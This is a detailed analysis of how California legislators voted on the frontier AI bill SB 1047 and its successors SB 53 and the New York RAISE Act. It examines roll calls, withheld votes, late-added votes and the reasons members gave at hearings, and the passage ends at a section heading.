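# Which arguments moved votes on SB 1047 and later frontier AI bills

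## What were the bills, and how can we tell what moved a vote?

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws on the most capable artificial intelligence models of their time, known as frontier models. The bills define these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. They aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down an electric grid. California and New York passed three of these bills in 2024 and 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December.

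For months, supporters told legislators that the dangers were real and opponents called them speculative. A roll call doesn't show whether these arguments changed any votes, because it records how legislators voted but not why. Legislators also follow their party, return favours, listen to lobbyists and think about the next election.

### The three bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, was the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that backs it and helps to draft it. Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both bills. The table draws on the final text of the vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and on a staff analysis of its successor, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's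 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The New York column describes the law with the changes that Hochul and the legislature agreed on.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Scott Wiener | Senator Scott Wiener | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a detailed safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, file statements with a new state office |
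| Who was covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Date passed | August 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Outcome | Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024 | Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025 | Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition of later changes |

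SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 makes the largest companies publish how they handle such risks but sets no standard for handling them.

A bill's text can change a great deal between votes. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created a state Frontier Model Division and required developers to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Wiener removed both provisions in August, so senators who voted in May and Assembly members who voted in August were judging different texts. SB 53 also changed after the Assembly privacy committee first passed it. It lost a requirement for independent audits, and its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

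### How a California bill moves

A bill starts in one house and goes to one or more policy committees, which consider its merits and often amend it. A majority of a committee's whole membership must vote for a bill to send it on, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The appropriations committee then estimates the bill's cost. If the cost reaches a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly), the bill generally goes onto a holding list called the "suspense file". Twice a year the committee quickly reads out which bills survive. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, the chairs typically give no public reason for these decisions, so a bill can die or change at this stage without a public argument to examine.

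Surviving bills go to a vote of the full house, then through the same stages in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, which is called a concurrence vote. For example, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate held its concurrence vote on SB 53 on September 13, 2025. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but that almost never happens.

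The *California Constitution* requires an ordinary bill to win a majority of the "membership" of each house, regardless of how many members vote. A bill therefore needs 41 ayes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate, and it fails in the Assembly with 40 ayes even if nobody votes no.

Recording neither an aye nor a no therefore has the effect of a no, and California legislators do it often. The news outlet CalMatters (2024) analysed more than a million votes by sitting legislators since 2017. Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time and had no recorded vote about 4.5% of the time. In 2023 at least 15 bills died because members withheld their votes. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assembly member, told CalMatters that members may withhold a vote to spare a colleague's feelings, to deny an activist group something to use later, or to be courted. A member who wants to be courted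 is bargaining, and may like or dislike the bill.

Some non-votes have no motive. A member who was present but didn't vote is recorded the same way as one who was ill at home, as "no vote recorded". Another CalMatters article (2024) describes a legislator whose staff attributed some of her missed votes to illness after the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, the month both houses voted on SB 1047.

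The record is also hard to interpret because it can include votes added after the result was known. Assembly rules (California State Assembly, *CA AR2*) let members add or change a vote later the same day, provided the outcome stays the same. In the Senate, only the two party leaders may do so after the presiding officer announces the result (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Vote Changes in the California Legislature*). Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 41 ayes, the minimum needed, and 9 noes, but the final record shows 48 and 16. If Fortune reported the announced count, fourteen members took a side after their votes could no longer change the result.

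### The science-fiction charge

The science-fiction charge is the claim that a bill addresses imagined or speculative AI dangers. The best argument for it concerns evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made that argument in a letter to Wiener dated August 7, 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of AI discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that no standard tests could yet show with confidence whether a model might cause a "critical harm", although the bill's liability rules relied on such tests. On this view, the bill would do definite harm, such as leading companies to stop releasing models for others to build on, in return for a benefit nobody could measure, and it would leave existing harms unaddressed. Andrew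 Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, similarly told KQED that the law should regulate concrete uses of AI, where the risks are visible, rather than the underlying technology.

Wiener replied within four days. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with fears out of "Terminator". He wrote that, whatever one thought of those fears, the bill dealt with tangible dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on banks and power grids. The two disagreed partly about what the bill covered and partly about how much proof a legislature needs before it acts. Neither side has an easy answer to the second question. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that early measures may turn out to be useless, while waiting for stronger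 evidence may make protection impossible.

### Six explanations of a vote

Strictly speaking, an argument persuaded a member only if it changed how the member voted. The reason a member gives afterwards may not be what changed the vote. If arguments about the risk persuaded a member, that member should have opposed the bill or held back at first, then heard the evidence at a hearing or briefing, and then supported the bill without any change to its text. The member should also support other bills on the same danger, including bills by legislators to whom the member owes nothing. The charge that the danger is science fiction can also persuade, in which case a member who had voted aye should vote no or not vote after a letter like Lofgren's. Members who supported a bill throughout may believe the arguments about the danger, but their votes are not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

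Redrafting moves votes differently, because a member can accept a softer bill without changing any belief about AI. If redrafting moved a vote, the member should have named the offending clause beforehand and switched after an amendment. CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* quotes Assemblymember Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat from the Bakersfield area, on this practice. Bains usually withholds a vote from a bill that seems fixable and waits to see whether the author fixes it: "Sometimes it does, and then I end up supporting." Organisations also state such conditions. By September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet had taken the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, in effect offering to drop their opposition if the bill changed.

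Party loyalty and deference to a bill's author could also explain votes. Democrats hold large majorities in both houses, and in 2025 they voted aye on bills 95% of the time on average. If loyalty explains the votes on AI, they should look like votes on other bills, with nearly all Democrats backing Wiener's bill whatever its subject, most noes coming from Republicans, and unhappy Democrats keeping quiet. Democrats have reason not to dissent. In 2023 Bains cast the only Democratic no on Newsom's bill against oil-company profits, and Democratic leaders briefly removed Bains from a committee.

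A Democratic aye is therefore weak evidence that the member was convinced of the danger. If a given Democrat has an even chance of being convinced, and convinced members always vote aye while the rest do so 95% of the time from habit, then seeing an aye raises the chance that the member is convinced from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. The habit is probably weaker on a contested bill, but even if unconvinced Democrats vote aye only 70% of the time, the chance rises only to about 59%. A Democratic no is far rarer and deserves much closer attention.

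If lobbying and campaign money moved votes, members who took more from a bill's opponents should be more likely than others in their party to vote no or not vote, and changes of position should follow meetings or donations. Decisions not to vote may matter more than no votes. Former lawmakers and Capitol insiders told CalMatters that members fear angering wealthy lobbying organisations, which have come to expect them to "hold off" when they will not vote aye. But a match between money and votes does not show which came first, because donors like to give to people who already agree with them.

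The election calendar offers a test of whether electoral calculation moved votes. The California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017) gives Assembly members two-year terms and senators four-year terms, with half the Senate up for election every two years. The final votes on SB 1047 took place about ten weeks before the November 2024 election. If fear of voters or hope of their approval drove the result, senators whose seats were up that year should have voted differently from those who had two years left, and members in close districts differently from members in safe ones. The effect should also be weaker in September 2025, when the next general election was more than a year away. Some of it would again appear as missing votes. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KPBS (2024) that politicians may think a missing vote is harder to use against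 them in a campaign ad than a no vote, a calculation he considers shortsighted.

Finally, members may have expected the governor to decide anyway. Voting aye carries little political risk if the governor will take responsibility for the outcome. It pleases the bill's author and sponsors, and the governor can still veto a bad bill. Members who thought this way would probably voice serious doubts in debate, perhaps talk of keeping the conversation going, vote aye, and make no effort to override a veto. In New York, the governor can negotiate a chapter amendment, a change to the bill that the legislature promises to pass later in exchange for the governor's signature. A New York legislator can vote for a text while expecting the governor to rewrite part of it.

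These explanations overlap. A lobbyist may obtain an amendment that wins over a doubtful member who may already have been looking for a reason to vote with the party.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The best evidence of what moved a vote is a legislator changing their vote after a specific event. The legislator's party and district usually stay the same, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. Swing legislators are therefore worth studying one by one. These are members who voted against most of their party, or who changed their vote between two votes on the same or a similar bill. The Senate voted on SB 1047 in May and again on concurrence in August, so most senators have two floor votes to compare. The Assembly held only one floor vote, so only members of the relevant committees have an earlier vote to compare.

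Even when a member switched positions, the cause can be hard to identify because several events happened close together. Lofgren wrote on August 7, Wiener answered on August 11, the main amendments came on August 15, and the Assembly voted on August 28. An Assembly member who withheld support in committee before August and then voted aye on the floor did so after both letters and the amendments, so we can't tell from timing alone which of them mattered. The evidence is stronger when the vote came soon after an event, or when the member had said in advance what would change their mind.

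A reason that a member gives at the time of the vote is weaker evidence. It may be sincere, but members speaking on the floor choose reasons that will sound respectable to their audience, and they hardly ever mention donors. Assembly members may also file a written explanation of a vote, but the limit is 50 words, which leaves little room to explain why they changed their minds. Many members give no reason, and when CalMatters asked legislators and their leaders why Democrats so seldom vote no, they repeatedly declined to explain.

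Reasons given after the decision, or by someone who benefits from a particular explanation, are the least reliable. When Newsom signed SB 53, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) credited a report that he had commissioned from academics and experts. In the same announcement, Wiener thanked the governor for his leadership. The report may well have mattered, but Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill and so had good reason to present the new one as the result of careful study. Wiener was unlikely to contradict the governor who had just signed his bill. Advocacy groups' explanations are also suspect, because winners gain from crediting their own campaign and losers gain from blaming the other side's money.

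An invented case shows how these rules work. An Assembly Democrat named Lindqvist sits on a policy committee that hears an AI bill in June, does not vote, and tells a reporter that the danger sounds far-fetched. In July, a biologist briefs Lindqvist on how a model might help someone make a pathogen. In mid-August, the bill's author deletes a clause that software firms in Lindqvist's district disliked. At the end of August, Lindqvist votes aye and gives a speech about pandemics.

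Persuasion could explain Lindqvist's aye, because the vote came after the briefing and the speech is about the danger. Redrafting could explain it equally well, because the vote also came after the amendment. Party loyalty could explain it too, because Lindqvist is a Democrat and Democrats nearly always vote for a Democrat's bill. The speech is little help in telling which explanation is right, since a loyal member or one who had won a concession could have given the same speech.

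Other facts would help us choose between these explanations. If Lindqvist had written to the bill's author in June asking to have that clause removed, redrafting would be the most likely explanation. A public promise of support in late July, before the amendment, would suggest the biologist's influence. If Lindqvist added the aye an hour after the bill had passed, loyalty or courtesy would be more plausible, since the vote could no longer affect the result. If Lindqvist backed a stricter bill on the same danger the next year, from a Republican author and against the wishes of the party's leaders, that would be better evidence of persuasion than the speech.

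## Who voted for and against SB 1047?

Legislators voted on SB 1047 ten times between April and August 2024, and it passed every time. The tallies below come from the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and most figures for missing votes come from LegiScan's *Votes*.

| Date in 2024 | Who voted | Ayes–noes | No vote recorded |
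|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | 2 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | 5 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee, to put the bill on the suspense file | 7–0 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee, to pass it | 5–0 | 2 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32–1 | 7 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | 3 |
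| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 2 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | Not listed |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48–16 | 15 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, concurrence vote | 30–9 | 1 |

One senator voted no in May, and 25 legislators had voted no on the floor of one house or the other by the end of August. Some of the later opponents had probably opposed the bill all along without voting. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* lists two senators with no recorded vote in the Appropriations Committee on May 16, the Republicans Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto. Neither voted on the Senate floor five days later. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists three Republicans on the Assembly privacy committee, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, as absent in June, though they may have been present and abstained. All three voted no in August.

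### How the Assembly divided

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record for August 28, lists the 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill and published a record of how each member voted, with party labels. Together they give this breakdown:

| | Aye | No | Not voting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
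| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 | 17 |
| All members | 48 | 16 | 15 | 79 |

One of the 80 seats was vacant, but the bill still needed 41 ayes. It received 48, so it would have failed if eight fewer members had voted for it.

The seven Democrats who voted no were Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia. The nine Republicans who voted no were Dixon, Hoover, Joe Patterson, Juan Alanis, Laurie Davies, Jim Patterson, Kate Sanchez, Tri Ta and Greg Wallis. Two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes.

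Democrats cast nearly all the aye votes, as party loyalty would predict, but they were far less united than usual. At their average rates, about 59 of the 62 Democrats (95%) would have voted aye and fewer than one would have voted no, but only 46 voted aye. Republicans were more hostile than usual, though they split between aye, no and no recorded vote. CalMatters found that Republicans vote no on 21% of bills on average and have no recorded vote on about 12%. On SB 1047, 53% voted no and 35% had no recorded vote.

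### Was the vote lopsided?

SB 1047 received three ayes for every no, but many other bills that day passed without any noes. The bills immediately before and after it, on tribal housing and product safety, both passed 77–0.

A fairer comparison is with bills that somebody opposed. This table, compiled from the Journal, sets SB 1047 beside five of them.

| Bill | Subject | Ayes–noes | Democratic noes | Republican noes | No vote recorded |
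|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | 48–16 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| AB 1840 | Home loans for undocumented residents | 53–18 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| SB 1216 | Transportation | 54–18 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| SB 1072 | Local government | 59–13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| SB 1193 | Aviation | 59–11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| AB 2655 | Election deepfakes | 59–8 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

SB 1047 had the fewest ayes of the six bills and the most missing votes. It drew an ordinary number of noes, but their party mix was unusual. Democrats cast seven noes on SB 1047 and only two on the other five bills combined. Four more bills that day drew at least eight noes each, none from a Democrat. Eight of the 17 Republicans did not vote against SB 1047, although all 17 voted no on the home-loan and transportation bills.

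Bills that business groups fight often end up with about 50 ayes. CalChamber's 2024 list includes a ban on certain employer meetings about politics, religion and unions (SB 399, 51–17), a bill on private investment in health care (AB 3129, 49–14) and a bill on automated decision tools (AB 2930, 50–14). SB 1047 received a typical number of ayes for this group. However, CalChamber's record shows no Democrat voting no on SB 399 or AB 2930, and only one, Bains, on AB 3129. Democrats who disliked those bills mostly avoided voting against them, but a good number voted against SB 1047. This suggests that a no vote on SB 1047 carried less of a penalty than usual or that the objections to it were stronger, though the roll call doesn't show which.

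### The fifteen who did not vote

Nine Democrats and six Republicans have no recorded vote on SB 1047. The Democrats are Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Sabrina Cervantes, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Liz Ortega, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. The Republicans are Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey.

Cervantes and Ortega were on sick leave, so their missing votes are not evidence of their views on the bill. The other 13 members who did not vote were at the Capitol that day, and each has a recorded aye on both the bill before SB 1047 and the bill after it. Some may have been away from their desks when the Assembly voted on SB 1047, but anyone who came back to add a vote on the neighbouring bills could have added one on this bill too. It is unlikely that all 13 overlooked it.

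There is more direct evidence that two of them were present. Nguyen chaired part of the debate, according to CalMatters' transcript of the session, and Chen presented a bill of his own a few minutes after the vote. CalChamber nevertheless marks Chen as absent and Cervantes, who was ill, as present but not voting. Their names are next to each other in its table, so someone probably swapped their entries.

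Some legislators who oppose a bill don't vote on it because, according to the lobbying group CalChamber, they are "unwilling to vote against a colleague" but willing to help the chamber defeat the colleague's bill. Not voting hinders passage exactly as a no vote does. CalChamber therefore counts a missing vote on a bill it opposes as a vote for its own position, unless the member was absent that day. A member can earn credit with the bill's opponents this way without appearing on the list of noes that the bill's author will read.

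Two of the 13 had talked to CalMatters that April about why legislators don't vote. Essayli, who had the highest rate of missing votes in the legislature at 23%, called not voting "a polite 'no'" and said it avoided retaliation from Democrats. Gallagher, the Assembly's Republican leader, said Republicans hold back when they may share a bill's aim but had no part in writing it and are unsure of its consequences. Both were speaking generally, months before the SB 1047 vote. But Essayli did vote no on the home-loan bill on the afternoon of August 28, after a long speech against it, so his missing vote on SB 1047 suggests milder opposition or some doubt.

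Of the 77 members present, 29 (38%) withheld support from the bill, with 16 voting against it and 13 not voting. We can't assume that all 13 opposed it. Some may have been undecided, and some may have owed a favour to each side.

### Votes added after the result

Like Fortune's early count of 41–9, other counts differed from the final record. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and the Benton Institute's news summary, *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom*, also reported 41–9. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reported 41–7. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced 49–15 the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*.

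According to the transcript, presiding officer Jim Wood closed the roll and announced, "Ayes: 41; noes: nine. Measure passes." So Fortune had reported the announced count, and the other fourteen votes, seven on each side, were added after the bill had passed. Wiener's count of 49–15 has the same total as the final 48–16, which could mean that one member later switched from aye to no. But the Journal records changed votes on two other bills that day and none on SB 1047, so a miscount is at least as likely.

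The first count of 41 ayes was the bare minimum, but it may not be a good guide to how many more were available, because a presiding officer who wants to move on can stop as soon as a bill has enough. AB 1780, a bill against legacy preferences in college admissions, also had exactly 41 when Wood closed the roll, and it ended the day at 62–0. Wood did have to work to reach 41 on SB 1047. He called for votes eight times before closing the roll, when three calls were normal. Steve Bennett, the Democrat who presented the bill for Wiener, had called it "a close bill" just before the vote.

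Comparing the announced counts in the transcript with the final ones in the Journal shows how common added votes were.

| Bill | Announced | Final | Ayes added | Noes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 984, public construction | 53–3 | 65–3 | 12 | 0 |
| SB 1187, tribal housing | 55–0 | 77–0 | 22 | 0 |
| SB 1047, frontier AI models | 41–9 | 48–16 | 7 | 7 |
| AB 2146, product safety | 50–0 | 77–0 | 27 | 0 |
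| AB 1780, college admissions | 41–0 | 62–0 | 21 | 0 |
| AB 1825, library books | 46–5 | 64–9 | 18 | 4 |

Twenty-two members voted late on tribal housing, even though the measure had no opposition and they had no reason to avoid the vote. They were presumably in meetings or talking in the corridor. Fifty members had voted on SB 1047 when Wood closed the roll, the same number as on the product safety bill minutes later. In both cases, 27 other members were at the Capitol but had not yet voted. On product safety, all 27 later voted aye. On SB 1047, seven later voted aye, seven voted no, and 13 never voted.

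Members who missed the first count on SB 1047 were as likely to oppose the bill as to support it, and were most likely not to vote at all. On the other five bills, votes added after the first count were overwhelmingly ayes. This split on SB 1047 is the best sign that the bill was more contested than its final margin suggests.

Once the result is settled, a member can please a bill's author by voting aye, or its opponents by voting no, without changing the outcome. Lobbyists know this. In its record of the August 30 vote on SB 399, CalChamber put an asterisk beside eight Democrats who had "laid off" until the bill had its 41 ayes. It marked nobody in this way on SB 1047, and neither the transcript nor the Journal identifies the late voters. SB 1047 drew nine noes at first and seven more later, and the final noes came from nine Republicans and seven Democrats. The seven Democrats may therefore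 all have waited until the bill was safe, in which case their votes did not affect the result. But the match may be a coincidence, and some of the seven may have voted no while the result was still undecided.

The floor debate and vote took about 15 minutes. They fall between Journal entries at 3:33 and 3:48 p.m., but those entries record changes of presiding officer, so the timing is approximate. Five members spoke, all in favour, and none of the 16 who voted no explained their vote on the floor. A debate this short and one-sided is unlikely to have changed many minds by itself.

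### From one no to nine in the Senate

The bill came before the same 40 senators twice. CalChamber's record shows that in May, Republican Shannon Grove cast the only no vote, while two other Republicans, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, voted aye. Seven senators did not vote. Ben Allen, a Democrat, was absent. The other six were Republicans Brian Dahle, Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello and Seyarto, and Marie Alvarado-Gil, a Democrat who joined the Republicans that August.

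Nine senators voted no on August 29. Grove and the seven senators who did not vote in May could account for at most eight of those votes, so at least one senator must have switched from aye to no. If Allen voted aye on his return, at least two must have switched.

By then the Senate had nine Republicans, and the simplest reading is that all nine voted no. Ochoa Bogh and Wilk would then have reversed their votes, and six others would have gone from abstaining to voting no. The tally alone does not prove this, but voting together would have been normal for Republicans that week. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2024) shows the Senate splitting 31–9 on the state budget and several procedural motions the day before the SB 1047 vote. On SB 399, two days after the SB 1047 vote, CalChamber lists the nine Republicans as the only no votes.

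If so, party explains most of the change. Redrafting also seems an unlikely cause, because Wiener softened the bill between the two Senate votes and opposition grew anyway. By August, Republicans may have heard from more opponents, or the bill may have become a Democratic cause. In either case, there is no sign in the Senate votes that arguments about catastrophic risk persuaded anyone.

### The swing legislators

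The Assembly's swing legislators are the nine members who broke with most of their party. The table compares their votes on SB 1047 with their votes on two other AI bills: AB 2930, which would have required companies to assess the effects of automated decision tools, and AB 2655, the deepfake bill. The last column shows how often each member voted with and against CalChamber on its 2024 priority bills, including SB 1047.

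| Member | SB 1047 | AB 2930 (May) | AB 2655 (same day) | With–against CalChamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bains (D) | No | Not voting | Aye | 6–3 |
| Irwin (D) | No | Aye | Aye | 8–3 |
| Low (D) | No | Aye | Aye | 4–5 |
| McCarty (D) | No | Aye | Aye | 3–7 |
| Petrie-Norris (D) | No | Aye | Aye | 8–2 |
| Luz Rivas (D) | No | Not voting | Aye | 4–4 |
| Valencia (D) | No | Not voting | Aye | 6–4 |
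| Mathis (R) | Aye | Absent | No | 2–3 |
| Waldron (R) | Aye | No | Not voting | 9–2 |

All seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 voted for the deepfake bill the same day, and four had voted for AB 2930 despite business opposition, so a general dislike of regulating AI doesn't explain their votes. Their votes fit the distinction Lofgren had drawn in her letter to Wiener three weeks earlier, between AI harms that already exist and those that might come. But no Democrat voted against either of the other bills, so the seven may have been following their party on those and opposed SB 1047 for a different reason.

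Sympathy with business explains some of the seven better than others. Petrie-Norris had one of the most business-friendly records of any Assembly Democrat. But two Democrats had the same score of 8–2, and Blanca Rubio voted aye while Rodriguez did not vote. McCarty usually voted against CalChamber but joined it on this bill. Low came from Cupertino, in Silicon Valley, and was running for Congress that year, as CalMatters reported, so he had his own reasons to consider technology companies and their employees. Bains had broken with the party before, on the oil-profits bill.

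Mathis, a Republican, is the most surprising of the ayes. He voted no that day on the deepfake, home-loan, transportation and local government bills, so he did not routinely help Democrats. He also spoke for SB 1047 before the vote. His aye is a good candidate for one that reflected a view about this particular bill, though nothing shows that he had once opposed it and been persuaded. The two Republican votes may have mattered more than they appear to in the final count. If Mathis and Waldron both voted before Wood closed the roll, Democrats had supplied only 39 of the first 41 ayes.

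Irwin's is the clearest change of position in the Assembly. On June 18 all eight Democrats on the privacy committee, including Irwin, voted for the bill, according to LegiScan. On the floor, Irwin voted no, while six of the other seven voted aye again and the seventh, Ortega, was ill. A committee aye only advances a bill, so she may have had doubts in June and voted aye as a courtesy. The text changed three more times before the floor vote, on July 3, August 19 and August 22. If the redrafting had driven her vote, she should have moved towards the bill, because the August changes addressed several of the industry's complaints.

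## What reasons did California legislators give, and was science fiction among them?

Twelve legislators besides Senator Wiener discussed SB 1047 at the Senate hearings of April 2 and April 23, 2024, and the Assembly hearing of June 18. None of them called the danger science fiction. Two mentioned science-fiction films, one as a joke and one as a serious warning about AI. Their objections were mostly about how the bill would work and whether a state should be the one to act.

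Committee members heard little argument before they voted. Each side could bring two main witnesses, who had two minutes each, and other speakers could give little more than their name, organisation and position. Members then questioned Wiener and sometimes the witnesses. The table draws on CalMatters' transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2 hearing, its *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) for April 23, and its *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) for June 18. The last column shows each member's vote when the bill first reached the floor of their house, in May for senators and in August for Assembly members.

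| Member | Main reasons or doubts | First floor vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Thomas Umberg (D) | The bill matters nationally, but its terms are unclear and it starts too soon | Aye |
| Sen. Dave Min (D) | AI is moving fast, but the state may lack skilled regulators | Aye |
| Sen. Aisha Wahab (D) | Government is behind on technology and has to start somewhere | Aye |
| Sen. María Elena Durazo (D) | Everyone should share in AI's benefits | Aye |
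| Sen. Roger Niello (R) | The danger is real, but one state cannot stop it | Not voting |
| Sen. Scott Wilk (R) | AI may be very dangerous, and Washington is not acting | Aye |
| Sen. Bob Archuleta (D) | Safety and security | Aye |
| Sen. Bill Dodd (D) | AI needs guardrails, and the amendments helped | Aye |
| Asm. Jacqui Irwin (D) | Why not wait? Can the state hire the experts? | No |
| Asm. Josh Hoover (R) | AI has risks, but is there a better balance? | No |
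| Asm. Joe Patterson (R) | Something needs to happen, but there was no time to study the rewrite | No |
| Asm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (D) | Catastrophes should be prevented, and companies already assess risks | Aye |

Guessing that every Democrat would vote aye and every Republican would not gives the right answer for ten of the twelve members. What members said about the danger predicts their votes less well. Niello, Hoover and Patterson all accepted that AI carried risks that needed attention, but none of them voted for the bill.

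### Danger, Congress and drafting

Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, made the fullest argument from danger. She asked whether lawmakers should wait until harm exists, as is usual in law, or prevent harms so severe that everyone should want to avoid them. She also argued that many companies already assessed such risks and that the European Union's AI law would require more of them, so her support rested partly on how little the bill required.

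Other supporters said less about catastrophe. Archuleta asked whether developers were taking security seriously enough. Wahab, who had worked in technology, talked about ransomware attacks on Bay Area cities and the effects of outages at big cloud providers. She used these failures of ordinary computing, which California had already seen, to argue that government always acts too late.

Five of the twelve discussed whether Congress would or should act instead. Wiener brought it up himself at every hearing, pointing out that Congress had passed no serious law on social media or data privacy. Wilk gave federal inaction as a reason for voting aye. Patterson agreed that Congress might never act but still voted no in August. Irwin asked what a former colleague, by then in Congress, was working on. Min worried that companies would cite a weak California law as proof that no federal one was needed.

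Niello made the hardest objection, which was that whatever California passed, the harm would still come if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. Wiener replied in April that a state law would matter because so much AI development happens in California. He gave a better answer in June, explaining that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California, wherever they built their models. The bill would still not cover a foreign developer that did no business in the state.

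Wiener later told CalMatters that he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted. So he and the opponents who preferred a federal law, including OpenAI, agreed that the federal government should ideally be the one to act. But Congress's failure to act is a reason to vote aye only if a legislator already thinks some government should.

Legislators spent the most time on April 2 discussing the bill's drafting. Umberg, the chair of the Judiciary Committee, called SB 1047 one of the most important bills of the year and then went through its defects with Wiener. He doubted that the state could have everything running by January 1, 2025, and he had heard that the computing threshold would soon be out of date. The bill let the attorney general sue on "reasonable cause" but didn't define the term. If an overseas company was 99% at fault and an American company 1%, the liability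 clause seemed to let a court make the American company pay for all the damage.

Wiener promised to work on these points, and Umberg said he trusted him because Wiener had "always dealt in good faith". By April 23 Wiener had clarified several provisions and deleted the liability clause, although he told the next committee that existing law on shared liability would still apply. Dodd, who chaired that committee, mentioned the amendments when he recommended an aye vote. So at least two Democratic chairs publicly tied their support to redrafting. Neither suggested that he would otherwise have voted no, and Umberg had predicted before the debate began that the bill would pass.

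Min and Irwin both doubted that the state could carry out its role under the bill. Min, who came from a banking background, said that federal agencies pay well to recruit the best people and that nobody had been pleased with how California's regulators handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Irwin said that people with the right technical skills were very hard to hire. Wiener answered that the bill set rules for companies and let the attorney general sue them, without asking a regulator to supervise AI closely. Min still voted aye, saying that the state had little time to act and that tight budgets would probably shrink the bill before it became law.

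SB 1047 would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies, so a senator could have voted for the bill for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. When Durazo complained that millions of Californians still had no internet connection and would be left out of AI too, Wiener pointed to CalCompute. On April 23 Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, spent her testimony on computing power and market concentration. She contrasted Meta's plan to buy 350,000 specialised chips with the 68 that Stanford's main AI lab owned. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, liked the CalCompute proposal, according to the committee analyses collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

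The Chamber of Progress argued that the rest of the bill would protect big companies from new rivals, because it treated models built on existing ones more leniently than models trained from scratch. Umberg called this a legitimate concern and asked for specific wording to fix it. Wiener refused to promise an amendment. He noted that Google, Meta and Amazon were members of the group and asked why the largest companies would complain about a bill that favoured them. His reply cast doubt on the group's motives but didn't address the difference in treatment. His stronger point was that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, which left out nearly every startup.

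### A senator who changed his mind

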